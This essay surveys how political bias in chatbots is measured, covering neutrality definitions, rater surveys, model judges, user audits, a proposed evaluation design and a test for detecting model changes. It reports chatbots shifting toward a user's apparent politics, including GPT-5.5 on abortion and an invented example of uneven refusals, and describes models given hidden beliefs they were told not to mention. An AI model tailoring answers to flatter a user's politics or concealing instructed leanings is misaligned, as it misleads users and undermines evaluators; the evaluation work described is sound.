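Which answer counts as neutral can depend on the definition used. Suppose a survey of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans finds the following approval for three invented answers to the same question.

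| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | **60%** | 40% | 40 points |
| B | 60% | 58% | 59% | **58%** | 2 points |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | **0 points** |

Answer A has the highest average approval, although most Republicans don't approve of it. Answer B has the highest approval from whichever party likes it less. Answer C has the smallest gap between the parties, but it might be a refusal that both parties dislike equally. C could also do best in a survey of perceived slant, since a refusal may not seem to lean either way.

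B wins under maximum equal approval. Both parties like B more than C, so the third step removes C before the gaps are compared. B then wins because its gap is much smaller than A's.

The rule can still go wrong when there are few answers to choose from. Suppose 90 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans approve of one answer, while 69 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans approve of another. Both answers stay on the frontier because neither is more popular with both parties. The rule then picks the second because its gap is smaller, even though Democratic approval is 21 points lower and Republican approval is only one point higher. Comparing the answers by their approval in the less favourable party would avoid this, because that figure is 70 percent for the first answer and 69 percent for the second.

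Stray and colleagues show that the two rules agree in theory if there is an answer on the frontier that both sides like equally. They also tried the alternatives on their data and found that the choice made little difference, largely because both sides already approved of the balanced answers almost equally.

Giving each side equal weight is itself a political choice. If 90 percent of people support a policy, the other 10 percent, as a group, count as much as the 90 percent. Stray and colleagues defend equal weighting as protection for minorities, but accept that other weights may sometimes be better.

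### Eight ways to be roughly neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, so they would expect any such rule to involve a choice of this kind. They point out that the ideal of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also impossible to verify, because testing a developer's intentions would require reading minds, and testing an answer's consequences would require knowing how it will affect politics. Finally, models learn from text and ratings that people produce, and those people have biases.

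They propose eight approximations instead. Four apply to a single answer. A chatbot can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or answer with a label that states its bias. Each has a drawback. For example, refusals frustrate users, and presenting every view can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

Three more approaches apply to a whole system, and two of them conflict. Under "uniform neutrality", a chatbot gives everyone much the same answer. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a model that shares their politics. GPT-5.5 tends to shift toward the user's view on abortion, which is a fault by the first standard but brings it closer to meeting the second. The third system-level approach is to disclose the system's bias.

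The last approximation is a market in which chatbots lean in different directions, so users as a group can find a range of views even though no single chatbot is neutral. The 2025 ratings were discouraging by this standard, whatever the size of each lean, because nearly all the models leaned the same way.

### When an accurate answer looks slanted

The main objection to asking people about slant is that they may see it in a true statement. Suppose the county's budget office estimates that Dana's ballot measure would cost $4 million a year, and that 60 percent of the measure's supporters and 58 percent of its opponents approve of an answer that omits this estimate. When the estimate is added, approval falls to 45 percent among supporters and rises to 66 percent among opponents. The average of the two rates falls from 59 to 55.5 percent, the lower rate falls from 58 to 45 percent, and the gap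 grows from 2 to 21 points, so the answer that leaves out the cost scores better in all three comparisons.

Hall accepts that how slanted an answer seems doesn't show whether it is correct. But he and his colleagues reply that their topics involve conflicts between values, which facts can't settle. They add that people in both parties saw slant on many topics, so Republicans' dislike of certain facts can't explain the results.

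The first part of this reply is true of the questions but less true of the answers. Whether to keep the death penalty depends on values, but whether it deters murder and who pays for a tariff are questions of fact. Raters judged each answer as a whole, so their ratings don't show whether an answer seemed slanted because it favored one side's values or because it included an accurate statement they didn't want to hear.

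The second part is stronger. Democrats have no obvious reason to resent facts that help their party, yet they saw a left-wing slant too. Some may have marked a true statement as left-leaning because Democrats often say it. But they were asked about bias, and people don't usually call a statement biased if they think it is true. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that Republican readers imagined the whole lean, but it does not show that accurate answers were never rated as biased for being accurate.

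Researchers could test this by showing some raters an answer with a verified fact and others the same answer without it. In 2025, Hall's team was planning a related study of questions on which the facts are clear. Hall suspected that an answer might seem biased simply because of its "I'll just tell you facts" tone.

Stray and colleagues also chose questions of value. They hypothesize that their method will still encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. This could fail in the ballot example, where supporters may object to the true figure more than opponents welcome it. It would be safer to check the answers for errors and important omissions first, then ask people about slant only in those that pass.

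### Can models replace the raters?

Hall says that companies can't afford to run surveys of this size regularly. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models, the obvious substitute for human raters, couldn't rate bias as their respondents did, though the models could write answers that seemed more neutral. Hall also doubts that the public would trust a company whose own model grades its products.

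Fu and colleagues checked their model judges against people. Three annotators placed 100 answers on a scale from extreme left to extreme right, and the correlation between their average ratings and those of three models was 0.626. The models' scores therefore accounted for about 39 percent (0.626 squared) of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers took the answers from the part of their experiment where the models agreed with each other least, which made the check harder. With only three annotators, some of the mismatch may also be noise in the human ratings.

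Agreement at this level is more useful for averaging over many answers than for judging a single one. The Algorithms+Elections Project used two model judges to study ChatGPT's memory and found that memory changed the scores by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Detecting a shift that small with human raters would take a very large survey. But the result shows only that the judges' scores moved, and readers might not have noticed any change.

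Stray and colleagues suggest that models could also simulate survey respondents and rate new answers, provided that researchers first check the simulated ratings against the human ones. Experiments by Feroz and Kunst show why that check is necessary. They had six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, simulate readers with the same demographic profiles as the human participants and rate the same headlines.

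In the first experiment, the simulated conservatives clearly preferred the headlines with milder words, although the wording had made no difference to real conservatives. An editor who trusted the simulations would have stopped there and published the milder words. In the second experiment, the simulations mostly got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated some of them. Three models wrongly predicted that liberals would turn against the reframed headlines. All six predicted that reframing would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side, but the human results showed no such pattern.

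## How evaluations could use people's own questions

In the rating studies, researchers chose the questions and members of the public judged the answers. Dana did both herself. An evaluation could take its questions from people like her and have a wider group judge the answers. Companies that ask users to look for faults in AI products have already run into many of the difficulties this would involve.

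### What companies learn from users

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in algorithm auditing. The interviewees had run focus groups, paid crowd workers to test products, or let users report harmful output within the product. They involved users mainly because their own teams missed problems. One interviewee worked on a product for a language that none of its developers spoke.

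Finding the right users was hard, and six of the 12 relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers. Users who got too little guidance sent vague reports, but too much guidance could make them look only for what the team already suspected.

The teams also couldn't simply go with the majority. If one person in 40 sees something wrong with an output, that person may be the only one who knows the subject or, in the case of political slant, the only one with a grudge. Evaluators therefore need to consider lone objections without letting them decide the score.

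Eight of the 12 said their companies would put some users' complaints ahead of others', and one called it a matter of "yelling power". Six worried about bad publicity. One recalled users who had looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. The 12 were enthusiasts, mostly at large American companies, so the average company probably did less.

### WeAudit

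In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website that guides users through an audit of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Most of its steps would also work for a chatbot.

Users can enter two prompts and see the pictures side by side. One participant saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the much higher-quality pictures of "Indian people". To help users think of prompts, the site offers examples from earlier expert audits and shows which topics other users have covered. The examples encourage users to consider what might harm them or people they care about.

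A user who finds a problem fills in a form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like. They can also tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity. Other users can then discuss the report, and a separate group checks it.

In the main study, 45 students used the site for 40 minutes and submitted 164 reports, 74 percent of which compared prompts. The researchers then had 84 crowd workers check the reports. On average, about 80 percent of the checkers said they understood why the reporter found the output harmful. This shows how clear the reports were, but a political evaluation would need more, because Luis may understand why Dana dislikes an answer and still think it fair.

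Ten people who evaluate generative AI at technology companies reviewed the results. They found the explanations of who might be harmed and why especially useful. Several would prioritize reports that had surprised other users, and some valued disagreements in which people gave their reasons. They also wanted users to rate how severe each problem was. But the system wasn't theirs to fix, so the study shows only what they thought they could act on.

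The reports covered a narrow range of harms. Race and gender made up 69 percent of the tags for affected groups, even though the site pointed out neglected topics. The site's examples also influenced what people reported. One user looked at an example about professional hairstyles and immediately submitted a report about professional headshots. A political version of the site that used the Trump poem as an example would probably receive many reports about poems.

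### What ordinary auditors overlook

In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people read descriptions of AI systems that governments might use, such as one that allocates public housing. They rated the risk of mistakes and named groups that the systems might harm. Participants gave higher risk ratings to the systems that the researchers considered more dangerous, and 81.5 percent named at least one group on the researchers' list. On average, though, they named only 52 percent of the listed groups.

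Participants tended to miss the same groups. They usually noticed risks related to race, but they found age in only 43 percent of the cases where the researchers expected it and parental status in 29 percent. If three people each found half the groups independently, together they would find about 88 percent (1 − 0.5³), but people with the same blind spots would find fewer. Adding more of them would help little, so an evaluation also needs people who notice different groups.

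Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between risk ratings and gender, age, income, education or minority status. They did not test for a link with party, so we can't tell whether Republicans and Democrats would notice different faults.

### A design in six steps

An evaluation of political slant could work as follows, with Dana's poem request as the example:

1. **Collect questions.** The evaluators invite a random sample of adults, with fixed shares of Democrats, Republicans and independents. They ask each person what they would ask a chatbot to find out whether it is biased. Dana submits her request for two poems.
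2. **Record the reason and the standard.** Before seeing any answer, Dana writes that a colleague told her chatbots lean left. She adds that fair poems would be about equally long and warm, with a note about disputes in both or in neither.
3. **Build the swapped version.** Dana's request already has one. But two presidents differ in more than party, so the evaluators add four more pairs of politicians with similar jobs and levels of popularity.
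4. **Vary the user and repeat.** Each request goes into a new chat ten times for a user who has revealed nothing, ten times for one who has praised Democratic policies, and ten times for one who has praised Republican policies. With two poems per pair, that makes 60 poems for each pair of politicians and 300 for all five.
5. **Have both sides judge blind.** Democrats, Republicans and independents see the poems without the chatbot's name or the user's politics. They say whether each pair meets Dana's standard and, if not, which side got the better poem.
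6. **Report by topic.** The evaluators publish separate results for each topic and each type of user, and count refusals on their own.

The second step reverses WeAudit's order. WeAudit's users describe a better output after seeing a bad one, whereas Dana would have to commit to a standard first. She couldn't see that the Republican's poem was shorter and then decide that stanza length matters. Her reason for asking also helps the evaluators choose a swap, because a request that tests for caution about politicians needs a different counterpart from one that tests for partisanship.

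Building the swapped version is harder than it looks. In *Templated or fully synthetic*, Chalkidis (2026) examined political prompts from public chat logs and found that on many topics they leaned mostly one way. Among requests for a chatbot's opinion on immigration, 44 leaned one way and 10 the other. An evaluation that used such questions without balancing them would mostly measure how a chatbot responds to one side.

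Filling in a template restores the balance but can produce prompts that nobody would write. One earlier collection included the position that "climate change is good", which hardly anyone holds. Three people ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. They put templated prompts first 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for real prompts and 36 percent for prompts an AI model had written from real examples. Language models picked out the templated prompts even more easily. In tests of two chatbots, templated and AI-written prompts also gave different estimates of the same model's political lean.

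Chalkidis told the AI model to match the two sides in intensity, and people who write swaps should match them too. If a user asks how a $15 minimum wage would benefit "anyone", the writer should ask with equal scorn how leaving the wage alone would benefit anyone. Someone from each side could confirm that people like them would ask their side's question.

Raters need a form that records how unequal two answers are separately from which side they favour. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses such a form for an AI judge. The judge scores a pair 0 for equal treatment, 1 for a subtle difference or 2 for an obvious one, and records the direction as left, right or none. On policy questions, evaluators can group raters by their answer to an ordinary poll question, as Stray and colleagues did.

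The results for one pair of presidents might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| What the user had revealed | Refused to praise the Democrat | Refused to praise the Republican | Complete pairs in which most raters of both parties said the Democrat got the better poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| Democratic views | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Republican views | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 9 |

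This chatbot adapts to its users' apparent politics. It more often refuses to praise the Republican, unless the user seems to be a Republican. If the evaluators had scored every incomplete pair as neutral, the first two rows would both show 4 slanted pairs out of 10. The chatbot's extra refusals for Democratic users would have hidden that the poems it did write for them were more one-sided.

### Tuning to known questions

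A developer can improve its score by fixing the answers to questions it knows in advance. A user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was and got the reply "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and WUSF (2025) reports that the new answer was "low fertility rates".

A change in one of a chatbot's answers is weak evidence of how its other answers changed. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters recreated older versions of Grok from its past system prompts and asked each version 41 political questions. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the updates up to July 11, 2025, had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. Someone who checked only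 the question about civilisation would have missed the answers that moved left.

To guard against tuning, evaluators could split each new collection at random, publish half and keep the other half secret. If a chatbot treats both sides equally in 96 percent of the published pairs but only 80 percent of the secret ones, and the sets are large, tuning is the likely reason. If the developer had fixed the underlying fault, the chatbot would do well on both. The evaluators could publish the secret half once they had replaced it, so outsiders could check the old results. This kind of evaluation has an advantage over a fixed questionnaire because people keep thinking of new questions.

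### Campaigns, accuracy and cost

An organised group could flood the collection with its own questions. If 1,000 people send in one question each and a campaign adds 5,000 about a single politician, the campaign supplies 83 percent of the total. Inviting only a random sample of people prevents this, but it also excludes anyone outside the sample who has found a real fault. Evaluators could accept questions from anyone and use the random sample to decide how much weight each topic gets.

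The federal government's rules for buying AI lack such a safeguard. Vendors must let users report biased answers, but a general inbox is enough, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Messages to an inbox can reveal a fault, but their number mainly reflects how many people chose to write.

Raters may also mark down an accurate answer because they dislike what it says, so fact-checkers should see the answers first. Asking raters for their reasons would also help. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues objected that Claude had called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". A developer can change that wording, but chatbots would become more one-sided if developers gave in to people who object to seeing the other side's case at all.

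Cost is the hardest problem to avoid. With 200 requests, two versions of each, three types of user and ten repeats, a chatbot has to write 12,000 answers, and every further type of user adds 4,000. Software can collect these answers cheaply, count refusals and measure length. But having ten people rate each of the 6,000 pairs of answers would take 60,000 ratings per chatbot.

They could instead have people rate one randomly chosen pair for each request and type of user, which would take 6,000 ratings per chatbot. Five chatbots would take 30,000, about as many as Stray and colleagues collected. Raters' responses to the seven statements in that study were so closely related that one or two statements would probably be enough.

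AI could take over only some of the work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for faults in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI helpers. The helpers raised the share of successful attempts from 4.0 to 14.2 percent and led people to try a wider range of attacks. But people often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. In a political evaluation, AI could safely suggest swapped wordings and group similar questions, but raters should not see the AI's opinion of an answer before giving their own.

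### Detecting a change from outside

A full evaluation might take weeks, and the chatbot may have changed again by then. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, offer a faster way to detect a change. They adapted a test that other researchers had designed to check whether two chatbots use the same system prompt.

The tester asks a chatbot the same few questions many times on two dates. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester averages the lists for each date, giving a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

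similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the two averages point in exactly the same direction, and lower the more they differ. Some difference will arise by chance, so the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates and recalculates the similarity each time. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, chance would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time, so the chatbot has probably changed.

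Kröger and Barkett tried this on four models by adding a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory to the system prompt. Across all their experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and falsely reported a change in 5 of 196 cases where the prompt stayed the same. It worked even when the prompt told the model not to mention its belief and the questions were about politics in general.

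The test shows that answers have changed, but not whether they moved left or right or were fair to begin with. Harmless edits, such as a typing error in the system prompt, can also trigger it, and so might a change in the news if the chatbot searches the web. A tester who checks every week and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The method works best as a signal to repeat the full evaluation.

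### A short version for one user

Dana can't recruit raters, but she can borrow the parts of the design that cost nothing:

1. Choose about five topics, including the one you need the chatbot for.
2. For each topic, write a request and its swapped version, and note what would count as fair.
3. Turn off memory and clear any custom instructions.
4. Put every request into a new chat.
5. Do the same with a second chatbot, using the same words.
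6. Compare each pair with your notes, and count refusals separately.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that ChatGPT can use a person's saved political views when it answers questions on other subjects. With memory off, Dana learns how the chatbot answers when it has no saved information about the user. If she normally leaves memory on, she could repeat a pair or two with it on to see whether the answers she gets differ.

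Testing two chatbots on five topics, with two requests per topic, requires 20 chats. Dana's first three questions took about four minutes, so all 20 chats would take just under half an hour. She could also paste the answers into a document without the chatbots' names and ask Luis to judge them using her notes.

Suppose both chatbots write the Republican a shorter poem, but only the first gives a weaker case against the ballot measure than for it. Dana then has a reason to prefer the second chatbot based on the ballot answers, but not the poems. She could ask both chatbots for the two cases again in new chats before choosing which chatbot's answers to read.
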